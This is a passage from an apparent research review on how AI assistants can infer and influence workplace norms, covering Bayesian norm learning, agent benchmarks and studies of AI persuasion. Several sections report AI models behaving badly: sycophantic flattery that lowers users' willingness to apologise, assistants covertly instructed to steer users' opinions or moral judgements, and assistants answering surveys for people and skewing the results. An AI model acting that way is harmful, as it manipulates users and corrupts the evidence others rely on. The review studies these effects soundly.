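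The method does work when a model misses a change in the norm. Suppose the firm surveys another 500 employees a year later, and the model's predictions for the whole staff are the same as before. The average predictions cancel when the firm subtracts one corrected estimate from the other, so the estimated change comes entirely from what employees said. The model makes each estimate slightly more precise without hiding the shift. The firm can enter each corrected estimate in its tracking filter as an ordinary survey result, with a variance of 4.6 squared points instead of 5.0. Between surveys, the firm has no new answers to correct the model with, so an assistant that relied only on the model's predictions could miss a change until the next survey.

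## Learning norms from behaviour and sanctions

Between surveys, an assistant that takes part in office meetings could update its estimate of the norm on recording. It could observe how often hosts ask before they record and how often colleagues object.

### What conduct and reactions can show

How often hosts ask is evidence of employees' empirical expectations, because employees form those expectations largely by watching the same hosts. It is weaker evidence of normative expectations, since hosts may ask out of habit. Sanctions are better evidence of normative expectations, because a colleague who tells a host "you might have asked" shows everyone present that at least one person thinks hosts should ask.

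However, a norm that nearly everyone obeys produces few sanctions to observe. If 98 of 100 hosts ask, and colleagues react to a third of the breaches, 100 meetings will produce less than one reaction on average. That office might look the same as one where hosts ask purely out of habit.

An observer who relies on conduct alone tends to infer norms that don't exist. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), a program observed three experienced agents, who never punished each other, in a simulated orchard for 300 steps and had to work out which of 68 possible norms they followed. When the agents followed five norms, the program found 83 per cent of them on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it inferred were real. For example, it inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, because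 they cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty. An AI assistant might likewise infer that an office bans recording meetings on Friday afternoons when the office just never meets then.

The program also made the opposite mistake. Farmers were obliged to pay cleaners, but had to chase them down first. The program often inferred from the resulting delays and failures that no obligation existed.

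Minor rules can partly make up for the shortage of sanctions. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) points out that a group with more rules gives observers more chances to see whether its members enforce them. In an office, someone might secretly record colleagues once a year, but people forget to mute their microphones every day. If colleagues readily complain about unmuted microphones, they would probably also complain about a recording they minded, so their silence after a recording is stronger evidence that they don't mind it.

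### Bayesian norm learning

Bayesian norm learning combines both kinds of evidence. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, developed a version for software agents that can be put in four steps:

1. List the candidate rules and decide how likely each one is at the start.
2. For each rule, calculate how probable the observed act, and any reaction to it, would be if that rule were in force.
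3. Multiply the odds between two rules by the ratio of these probabilities.
4. Repeat with the next observation.

Cranefield and colleagues compare each candidate norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms. Their calculation allows for breaches that people don't notice or choose not to punish. It also includes a small probability that someone punishes an act for reasons unrelated to any norm, such as malice.

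Suppose an assistant is considering two rules. Under rule A, hosts must ask before recording, and under rule B they may record without asking. The assistant assumes that 80 per cent of hosts ask under rule A and 40 per cent under rule B. If a host doesn't ask, someone objects 30 per cent of the time under rule A and 5 per cent under rule B. Nobody objects to a host who asks.

| What happens in the meeting | Probability under rule A | Probability under rule B | Ratio |
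|---|---|---|---|
| Host asks | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Host doesn't ask, and someone objects | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 2 |
| Host doesn't ask, and nobody objects | 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 | about 0.25 |

The assistant starts with even odds. The first two hosts ask, which raises the odds for rule A to 4 to 1. The third host records silently and nobody objects, so the odds fall back to about even. The fourth also records silently, but a colleague objects, and the fifth asks. The odds return to about 4 to 1, so the assistant is about 80 per cent sure of rule A.

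In the fourth meeting, the silent recording on its own favoured rule B by 3 to 1, but the objection favoured rule A by 6 to 1.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. If people who mind rarely say so, and object only 5 per cent of the time under either rule, their reactions give no information about which rule holds. The original office of 100 may be like this, because employees who wrongly think that few colleagues share their view tend to keep quiet. An assistant that expected them to object 30 per cent of the time under rule A would wrongly count their silence as evidence for rule B.

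### When the rule changes midway

Suppose that rule A holds for 20 meetings. Sixteen hosts ask, three record silently without reaction, and one records silently and draws an objection. The odds for rule A are now about 1,900 to 1. Then the office changes to rule B. In the next ten meetings, four hosts ask and six record silently without reaction, which is typical of rule B.

An assistant that gives all 30 meetings equal weight will be slow to notice. It can avoid this by assuming, before each meeting, a 2 per cent chance that the rule has just switched. If p is its probability for rule A after the last meeting, it starts the next one with

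0.98p + 0.02(1 − p).

This has the same purpose as the drift variance in the tracking filter. The table compares the two approaches when the first, fourth, sixth and ninth of the ten hosts ask and the others don't. The right-hand column also depends slightly on the order of the earlier meetings. The hosts of the last few of those meetings all asked.

| Meetings since the change | Probability of rule A, all evidence weighted equally | Probability of rule A, allowing for a switch |
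|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 57% |
| 5 | 99% | 38% |
| 8 | 93% | 7% |
| 10 | 87% | 5% |

Weighting all 30 meetings equally is correct if one rule held throughout, in which case the meetings together favour rule A. The delay also grows with the amount of old evidence. After 200 meetings like the first 20, the assistant would need about 130 meetings under rule B before it favoured rule B. If it allows for a switch, the odds for rule A at the start of a meeting can never exceed 49 to 1, so it needs only about five meetings under rule B, however long the history.

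This also makes the assistant easier to mislead. Three silent recordings in a row that drew no reaction would reduce its confidence in rule A from 98 to 24 per cent, even if rule A still held. A developer can also add an alarm, as for survey results. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes one for networks of AI agents that limits false alarms by sharing a fixed budget of alerts among all the norms it monitors.

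### Invented norms and a newcomer

Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, so researchers have to test whether they can learn a norm by interacting with a group. Wynn and colleagues tested this with 48 invented norms, which a model could not recall from training. Some required a particular symbol, length or phrase, and others required a made-up word, such as "plok" instead of "therefore".

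A newcomer agent discussed 50 hard multiple-choice questions with two established agents that knew the norm. If the newcomer's latest message followed the norm, the established agents shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise they replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and mostly took part later.

With only a memory of the last ten discussions, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 per cent. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component, which they call a normative module, to edit the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four designs:

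- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble the established agents' messages.
- Infer + Edit first writes down what the rule seems to be, then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages that the group accepted with ones it refused.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each agent seems to believe the norm is and how strongly it enforces it.

The modules helped to varying degrees. With Direct Edit, the best design, messages followed the norm about 61 per cent of the time. The model inside the module mattered as much as the design. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69 per cent across the designs, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano averaged about 35 per cent. Infer + Edit ranged from 63 per cent with Gemma to 6 per cent with Qwen.

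| Kind of norm | Example | Average share of messages that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Add a symbol or fixed phrase | Include a check mark | 61% |
| Put a made-up word in a fixed place | Begin with "gramblix" | about 45% |
| Use a word at least so many times | "AI" at least three times | 42% |
| Control the whole message | Fewer than 30 words | 32% |
| Replace a word throughout | "plok" for "therefore" | 30% |
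| Use a word an exact number of times | "true" exactly twice | 17% |

Some of these failures may have come from trouble following the rule rather than learning it, since small models count words badly even when told to count them. But that can't explain why Qwen, using Direct Edit, began 62 per cent of its messages with the required word when it was "gramblix" and only 2 per cent when it was "zorbax".

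#### Copying irrelevant habits

In another experiment, the established agents also had unenforced personal habits unrelated to the norm, and the newcomer copied these too. Models that followed the norm better also copied more habits, and many models copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the module's written rule correctly included the norm, a lightning bolt, but also required a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which give more weight to sanctions, copied the habits somewhat less.

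Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage for the newcomer. They limited its messages to 200 words and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The newcomer and its module were both told about the limit, which made the sonnets worth ignoring, but accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all the models, and by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. Children, by contrast, copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

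Wynn and colleagues infer from this drop in scores that the models kept copying. But the long habits may also have made the real norm harder to spot, which would lower the scores even if a model copied less.

If the two most senior hosts in an office always ask before recording and always open with a joke about the weather, an assistant with this weakness might wrongly treat the joke as compulsory.

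The setting was simpler than an office in most respects. The established agents always followed one fixed norm and refused to help after every breach, whereas colleagues disagree, break their own rules and often ignore breaches. The norms concerned only the form of a message, and all the discussions used questions from one test. The newcomer in the main experiments was Gemma 3 4B, a small model.

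### Stronger models and subtler sanctions

Stronger models do better, but not well enough to rely on. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer in simulated settings such as a café, where a hidden norm might forbid one exit or require people to queue in a zigzag. A red cross marked anyone who broke the norm. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without breaking it. As the newcomer, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55 per cent of these tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24 per cent. When told the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91 per cent, so its main difficulty was learning the norm. People succeeded in 88 per cent, but that figure counts only the best performance on each norm.

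These results partly qualify the finding about copying. Li and colleagues gave the other agents an irrelevant habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms it had already mastered. The model never treated the habit as the norm, although its success rate fell on two of the eight. It might do worse on norms that are harder for it.

The models learned most from their own breaches, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It watched 173 moves break this supposed rule and go unpunished, but gave up the belief only after its own move was penalised. An assistant that learned this way would find out that people mind being secretly recorded, for example, only after it had recorded them and upset them.

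Real sanctions are also harder to recognise than a red cross. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested language models in simulated group chats where the other members, also language models, enforced a hidden norm. The models being tested backed down or apologised after 80 per cent of direct rebukes but only 61 per cent of mocking replies. Habits from training also reduced compliance. The models complied 99 per cent of the time when the norm was to address people informally, but only 64 per cent when it was to address them formally.

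All three studies kept the norm fixed while the newcomer was learning it, so they don't test whether a model can detect from behaviour alone that a norm has changed.

### Groups that conform in public

Observation is especially misleading when most people act against their own views. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) created this situation with groups of 20 language-model agents. In each of 100 scenarios, such as an order to return to the office, 16 agents received a private belief against the policy and four received one in favour. The group then discussed the policy. Across eight models, between 64 and 94 per cent of the opponents said something neutral or supportive in public.

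After the discussion, YS privately asked opponents running on three of the models what share of the group opposed the policy. The true share was 80 per cent.

| Model | Opponents who conformed in public | Average estimate of private opposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 49% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 42% |

The more the agents conformed, the lower their estimates of opposition were, but the estimates were still much higher than the discussion alone would suggest. If 87 per cent of opponents conform, only about 10 per cent of the group (0.80 × 13) speaks against the policy, but GPT-4o's average estimate was 49 per cent. The agents may have allowed for others hiding their views or generalised from their own opposition. An assistant that only read the transcript would have no opposition of its own to generalise from, so it could do worse.

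The estimates have several weaknesses as evidence about observation. The agents were participants, and their instructions told them to fit in and said that most others seemed supportive. Removing the statement about others' support reduced conformity by only about 3 points on average, but YS reports no estimates from agents who did not receive it. The scoring also relied on keywords, and agreed with human judges 82 per cent of the time. One of the Kimi figures must be wrong, because the average estimate of opposition could not be 42 per cent if only 0.1 per cent of its agents put opposition below half.

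These errors resemble pluralistic ignorance among people, but they don't show how large the error would be in a human group. They are still a reason to test an assistant on discussions where the participants' private views are known. Until it passes such a test, the assistant should report what people said in a meeting without presenting it as what they think.

### Forums, moderators and published dilemmas

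Real communities leave written records of their norms. Forum users judge one another's behaviour, moderators remove posts, and broadcasters publish dilemmas with advice. These records are easy to collect, often carry dates, and include situations that no survey has covered.

*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. The programme has had the same format since 2003, so a researcher could compare advice from different years. However, the collection leaves out episodes, usually older ones, that have no published list of dilemmas.

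The people in such records are not a representative sample of the population. Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that the producers may choose entertaining dilemmas over common ones, and that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air. Listeners also have little reason to write in about a norm that everybody accepts, so well-established norms leave few traces here too. On the forum site Reddit, researchers usually don't know users' cultural backgrounds, and most users of its larger forums are American, so their verdicts may not match the norms of an office in Riyadh or Copenhagen.

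A removed post shows that a moderator objected to it or that the moderator's software flagged it, but other members may not have minded. Moderation records also leave out members who kept quiet because they knew the rule, and those who disliked the rule and left.

Visible anger can overstate a norm because angry people are more likely to comment. Suppose 1,000 people read a post by someone who secretly recorded a meeting. Thirty are outraged, and half of them comment. The other 970 see nothing wrong, and 1 per cent of them comment. That makes 15 hostile comments and about 10 friendly ones, so 60 per cent of the comments are hostile even though only 3 per cent of readers object. Collecting more posts would not correct this, because angry readers would be overrepresented in those comments too.

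Angry comments under the same post are not independent observations, since commenters read one another and some may join in because others already have. An assistant that multiplied its odds once for each of 500 hostile comments would become almost certain from one incident. It should also allow for people who would object to almost anything. In the two-rule example, an objection favours rule A by 6 to 1 because people object to only 5 per cent of silent recordings under rule B. If they objected to 25 per cent, an objection would favour rule A by only 1.2 to 1.

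Judging a norm by people's anger can also underestimate it, if people are afraid to criticise a powerful member or if they show disapproval by ignoring the post. A developer can't correct for either error without knowing who stayed silent and why, which again requires asking people.

The records are more useful for working out what to ask. If people arguing on forums about recorded meetings often bring up whether a manager saw the transcript, the developer can add that detail to the vignettes and survey the employees concerned.

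## Evidence that assistants change opinions and conduct

Someone who learns norms from surveys, meetings and forums assumes that people produced the evidence. Assistants now take part in all of these, and they can affect later measurements by changing what people think or do, answering surveys in people's place, or writing the posts and emails from which a developer infers a norm.

Suppose the office of 100 repeats its survey a year after everyone received an assistant. In the first survey, 60 employees favoured asking before recording. If assistants have since persuaded 10 of them that asking is unnecessary, the new survey will correctly show 50. But suppose instead that nobody has changed their mind, and 20 employees let the assistant fill in the form, which it always does in favour of asking. About 12 of those 20 would have given that answer anyway, so the other 8 or so raise the result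 to about 68 when the true number is still 60. A staff forum could mislead in the same way if assistants drafted the posts and added a polite line about consent that the employees didn't much care about.

A developer can try to remove machine-written answers and posts from the data. But clean data can't restore the independence of people whom assistants have already influenced, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026). They also caution that most studies of people relying on AI measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe consequential decisions.

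### Writing with suggestions on the screen

The best-known experiment on this influence is reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3. Hidden instructions steered GPT-3 towards arguing either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

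People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. The opinions in their posts differed from the control group's by about half a standard deviation. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. This effect was smaller, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

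Laziness explains only part of the effect on the posts. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about a third of a standard deviation among those who took four to six minutes. Only 10 per cent of participants who agreed with the assistant's slant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Noticing may not help much, because *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study in which biased writing assistants shifted attitudes even when people knew about the bias in advance.

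*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People who write with AI suggestions spend less effort recalling ideas and more on judging and developing the ones on the screen. An employee writing an email about recording policy considers whether the suggested sentence about efficiency is true, when they might otherwise have remembered the leaked transcript.

Jakesch's team made the assistant as one-sided as they could, to find out what effect was possible, and measured attitudes in the same sitting. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far an ordinary assistant moves people or how long the change lasts.

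An assistant can also lean in one direction without being told to. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 60 people in India and 58 in the US write in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and then write an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some received short suggestions from GPT-4o. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

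Indian and American texts were more alike when written with suggestions. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (0.44 standard deviations) on a measure where 1 means the same content and style. To find out which group's writing had changed, Agarwal and colleagues compared each country's assisted texts with the other's unassisted ones. The suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to be the reason, because the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

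The emails are the most direct evidence about norms, because how to ask a superior for a favour is a matter of manners. A simple statistical model told Indian from American emails 83 per cent of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60 per cent of the time when they had suggestions. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 55 per cent of the time. With only 118 emails, the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

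The Indian participants may have kept the same view of how to address a boss, but a boss who reads many such emails sees only the new style and may conclude that employees now prefer it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates how using AI to write distorts readers' impressions of writers and their opinions. If those impressions are wrong for most people in a group, the result is pluralistic ignorance.

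### Advice about conflicts and moral judgements

An assistant's advice can affect how people treat one another. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51 per cent of a set of Reddit disputes where the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

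In three experiments, 2,405 people in the US received either a sycophantic reply about a conflict or one that didn't automatically take their side. They then rated on seven-point scales how right they were and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the sycophantic reply changed the ratings compared with the other reply.

| Situation | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
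|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Participant's own past conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is closest to real use, but half a point is still a substantial change after one conversation. Labelling the reply as AI-written made no significant difference, so disclosure alone is unlikely to protect people. Because both groups received advice, the experiments show that the two kinds of advice have different effects, but not how either compares with no advice.

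Cheng and colleagues measured whether people thought they owed an apology, not whether they thought wrongdoers should apologise. Someone can hold that norm firmly and still be convinced that they did nothing wrong. If many people reached that conclusion, the norm itself might weaken, since apologies would become rarer and everyone would come to expect fewer of them. The experiments did not test for this wider effect.

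Teng and colleagues tested moral judgements more directly. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

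Where the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the other four acts changed by no more than 0.2. Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

These results need caution. The first comparison covers only 26 people, because the others had no suitable low ratings or missed the follow-up. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way by chance when people repeat them. The other four acts are a poor check on this drift, because their average rating was near the middle from the start. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out such drift, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random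 would have been a simpler way to control for it. Opinions on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed less consistently than moral judgements, so there is little sign that the chatbot changed people's willingness to support sanctions.

### Five days of talking to a chatbot

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the experiment that comes closest to measuring a change in norms. In it, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. Before and after, they rated how acceptable it is for people to turn to chatbots for various purposes.

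| It is acceptable for people to… | Average change in rating |
|---|---|
| seek advice from chatbots | +0.17 |
| seek care from chatbots | +0.45 |
| seek friendship from chatbots | +0.47 |
| share intimate information with AI | +0.74 |

Every participant used a chatbot, so nobody knows how much the ratings would have risen without one. Some of the increase may have come from participants answering the same questions twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is more reliable, because Akbulut and colleagues assigned participants to versions at random. People whose chatbot used personal information about them ended up slightly less accepting (by about 0.2 standard deviations) of seeking advice from chatbots than people whose chatbot didn't.

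These ratings measure personal normative beliefs. They don't show whether participants came to think that *other* people accept confiding in a chatbot, which is what Bicchieri's definition requires. The other experiments were even further from measuring norms. Jakesch's participants gave their opinion about the effects of social media, Agarwal's team measured wording, and Cheng's participants judged their own conduct in one dispute.

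A firm could test for an effect on normative expectations by randomly dividing its teams into two groups. The assistant would ask everyone's permission aloud before each recording in the first group, and only display the usual notice in the second. After a month, the firm could survey everyone with the two-step method. If private support for asking was 60 per cent in both groups, but the average guess at colleagues' support was 40 per cent in the first and 25 per cent in the second, the assistant would have changed what people believe about their colleagues' opinions but not the opinions themselves, an effect that a survey of opinions alone would miss.

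### Narrower disagreement and fewer errors

An assistant can bring people's opinions closer together without changing the direction in which they shift. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on a policy question with an AI guide before discussing it in a group. Their opinions moved in the same direction as those of participants who had prepared in other ways. Discussion reduced the distance between the most extreme opinions in every condition, and reduced it most among people who had prepared with the AI.

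The Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements on which a group might agree, had a similar effect. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided after using it. The first drafts gave majority and minority views proportionate weight, but later drafts, written after participants' criticism, gave minority views extra weight. Lighter assistance may not change opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model rephrased political messages more politely. The conversations improved, but people's policy positions didn't systematically shift.

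Tracking only average opinion would miss this kind of change. If five colleagues rate secret recording at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 before a discussion and at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 afterwards, the average stays at 5 but the distance between the extremes halves. Whether that is an improvement depends on why they moved. They may have heard good arguments, or those at the extremes may have stopped defending their views. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) suggests that people who talk to an agreeable chatbot may carry its style into later discussions with people, though it leaves the mechanism for future experiments. That would make silence and polite assent in a meeting weaker evidence of what people think.

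Assistants can also make each person's work more varied while making different people's work more alike. In Agarwal's experiment, the suggestions increased the variety of words in the average Indian participant's text, but also made the texts more similar to one another. Researchers who report that AI "increases diversity" therefore have to specify whether they mean within one person's work or across a population, because only diversity across a population matters for norms.

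Persuasion can be useful when people are wrong. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in their most strongly held financial misconception by about 30 points more than their belief in neutral statements, on a scale from −100 to 100. The change was still detectable ten days later. The employees who think only 25 of their 100 colleagues favour asking are also wrong about a fact, so an assistant with a survey to cite might correct them just as well.

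The same persuasiveness is a danger outside a survey. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared assistants that had been helpful to different degrees in earlier conversations. When participants learned after each conversation how good the advice had been, they adjusted how much they relied on the assistant. Without that feedback, a bad record did not make an assistant less persuasive, and neither did arguing for something false.

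People rarely get feedback about norms. An employee whose assistant says that nobody minds being recorded will probably never find out that 60 colleagues do, because those colleagues keep quiet. An assistant's mistakes about norms may therefore go uncorrected for longer than its mistakes about train times.

### A year of conversations with ChatGPT

Experiments last minutes or days. To look for longer-term effects, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyzed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had through a website offering access to ChatGPT. They suspected a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, then learn from those users again. This loop would make the ideas in users' messages less diverse, especially after the site switched to a newer version of the model.

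To measure diversity, they used a language model to extract concepts from the conversations and arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They then drew random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch containing each pair. A score of 1 means no branch smaller than the whole tree contains any of the pairs, and 0 means all the concepts are identical. For example, if the tree had 10,000 concepts and every pair shared a branch of 100, the score would be 0.5. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

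Over the year, this diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The results were more consistent for version changes. The researchers had enough data to examine three, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5, and the trend in diversity bent downwards at each. A gradual change in society would be unlikely to bend the trend on those dates.

The decline in diversity after new versions could have several other causes, such as a new version attracting different users. Qiu and colleagues checked this by following the same heavy users over time. New versions were associated with a decline on all six measures of diversity, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline on the main measure, among 181 users, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). This makes a change of users less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out.

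People may also have used the new version for different tasks. When the researchers removed messages that seemed to come from automated programs, the drop across all subjects after the later GPT-3.5 switch was no longer statistically significant, so a change in tasks may have produced some of that drop. Limiting the main analysis to moral, political and religious concepts helps, but the tasks that involve those concepts can change too. If students start using a new version for essays on the same set text, the political concepts in their messages will become less diverse.

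New features are the hardest explanation to exclude because they are released together with whatever the new version has learned from recent users, so an analysis of dates can't separate the two. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and suggest that AI companies could run randomised experiments. One option would be to keep some users on the old version for several months, give others the full update, and give a third group an update with the same new features but no recent user data. A difference between the two updated groups would be good evidence for the loop.

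Even a perfect experiment of this kind would measure what people write about, not what they believe. People who argue for army rule mention much the same concepts as people who argue against it, so the score might not move if half the users changed sides. The score could also fall if all the users lost interest in the subject, without any of them changing their minds.

### How models judge people who refuse to help

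Assistants could also influence norms through how they judge people. For example, someone might ask an assistant whether it was wrong to refuse to share notes with a colleague who never shares theirs. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, put 43,200 short cases of this kind to 21 language models. In each case, one person helped or refused to help someone with a good or bad reputation, and the model had to judge whether the first person was good or bad.

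Nearly all the models judged it good to help people with good reputations and bad to refuse them, but their judgments differed on how to treat people with bad reputations. Researchers who study cooperation distinguish four rules for this, and Pires and colleagues simulated what would happen if everyone in a population of 100 judged others by one of these rules. The simulated people gradually copied the most successful strategies, and each person gained five times as much from receiving help as they lost by giving it.

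| Rule | Someone who helps a bad person is… | Someone who refuses to help a bad person is… | Level of cooperation, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | good | good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 0.24 |

Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

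These levels assume that everybody agrees on who has a good reputation. When the simulated people formed their own opinions, cooperation under Llama's rule fell almost to zero. Under stern judging, an observer condemns the refusal if they think the uncooperative colleague is good and praises it if they think he is bad, so one disagreement produces another. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule was close to image scoring, which ignores the other person's reputation. Cooperation under this rule was only moderate, but it fell much less when opinions differed.

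Telling a model to promote cooperation can therefore backfire. When Pires and colleagues told several models to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards image scoring. Image scoring would help in a group whose members disagree about reputations, but simple standing would do better in a group whose members agree. A developer would need to know which kind of group it was dealing with.

The study shows that models apply different norms and that these differences could matter. Its simulation assumes that people adopt the models' verdicts, so it provides no evidence that they do. In a real office, people would also hear from colleagues who know why the notes weren't shared.

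### Survey answers and texts from a machine

An assistant that answers a survey itself can distort the measurement without influencing anybody. Gong, Sanders and Schneier found that simulated respondents agree with one another more than real people do, so they would make a divided office look more united. Models also tend to miss recent shifts in opinion, so their answers could hide a real change.

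Assistants can also make opinion appear to shift when it hasn't. Suppose 60 per cent of a large firm's employees think people should ask before recording, and assistants that fill in survey forms for employees always answer that people should. If assistants complete 5 per cent of the forms one year and 15 per cent the next, measured support rises from 62 to 66 per cent, though no employee has changed their mind.

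Detection helps if it is accurate. If assistants completed 100 of 1,000 forms and measured support was 64 per cent, a detector that caught 80 of the 100 and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the genuine forms would bring the figure down to about 61. If newer assistants were harder to recognise and the detector caught only 20, the figure would still be above 63. In both cases the firm would also discard 45 genuine forms, which could add a new bias if the detector wrongly rejected some kinds of employee more often than others. A multiple-choice form has no prose to examine, so a detector would have to rely on other signs, such as how quickly someone answered.

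For written text, there are estimates of how much AI contributes. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, collect several from other researchers:

- Language models processed at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024.
- They may have substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text of peer reviews at several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024.
- By late 2024, they had helped to write about 14 per cent of the text of United Nations press releases and up to 24 per cent of that of corporate press releases.

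The shares are probably higher now, since far more people use assistants. But they all come from formal writing, and a developer studying manners will look at forums and everyday messages, where the share could be quite different. The figures are also estimates for whole collections, so a developer who knows that AI contributed to about 14 per cent of a collection still can't tell which posts to leave out.

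Often a person's writing can't be clearly separated from the assistant's. In Jakesch's experiment, participants with an assistant wrote 63 per cent of their sentences alone, accepted 11.5 per cent entirely from the model, and wrote the remaining quarter together with it. A sentence that someone began, let the assistant finish and then approved is partly evidence of what that person thinks.

Vocabulary is also becoming a less reliable sign of AI writing. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a preprint that found that words typical of language models have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release, and that people pick up such words after brief exposure to a chatbot. A detector that looked for those words would reject some posts that people wrote without AI.

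A developer can avoid much of this problem by interviewing a random tenth of the survey's sample in person. People may give an interviewer answers that make them look better, so a single comparison with the online forms proves little. But if the gap between the interviews and the forms widens from year to year while the questions and interviewers stay the same, machine-written answers are one of the first explanations to check.

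## When the estimate changes the norm it measures

An assistant that reports a norm can change it and then measure its own influence. Suppose it tells employees that most of their colleagues want people to ask before recording. Some who had no strong view start asking, others come to expect to be asked, and support for the rule is higher in the next survey.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Predictions can also be self-defeating. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a service that reports light traffic on a road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and congest it. Statements about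 norms will often be self-fulfilling, because conditional followers are more willing to follow a rule when they believe that others do.

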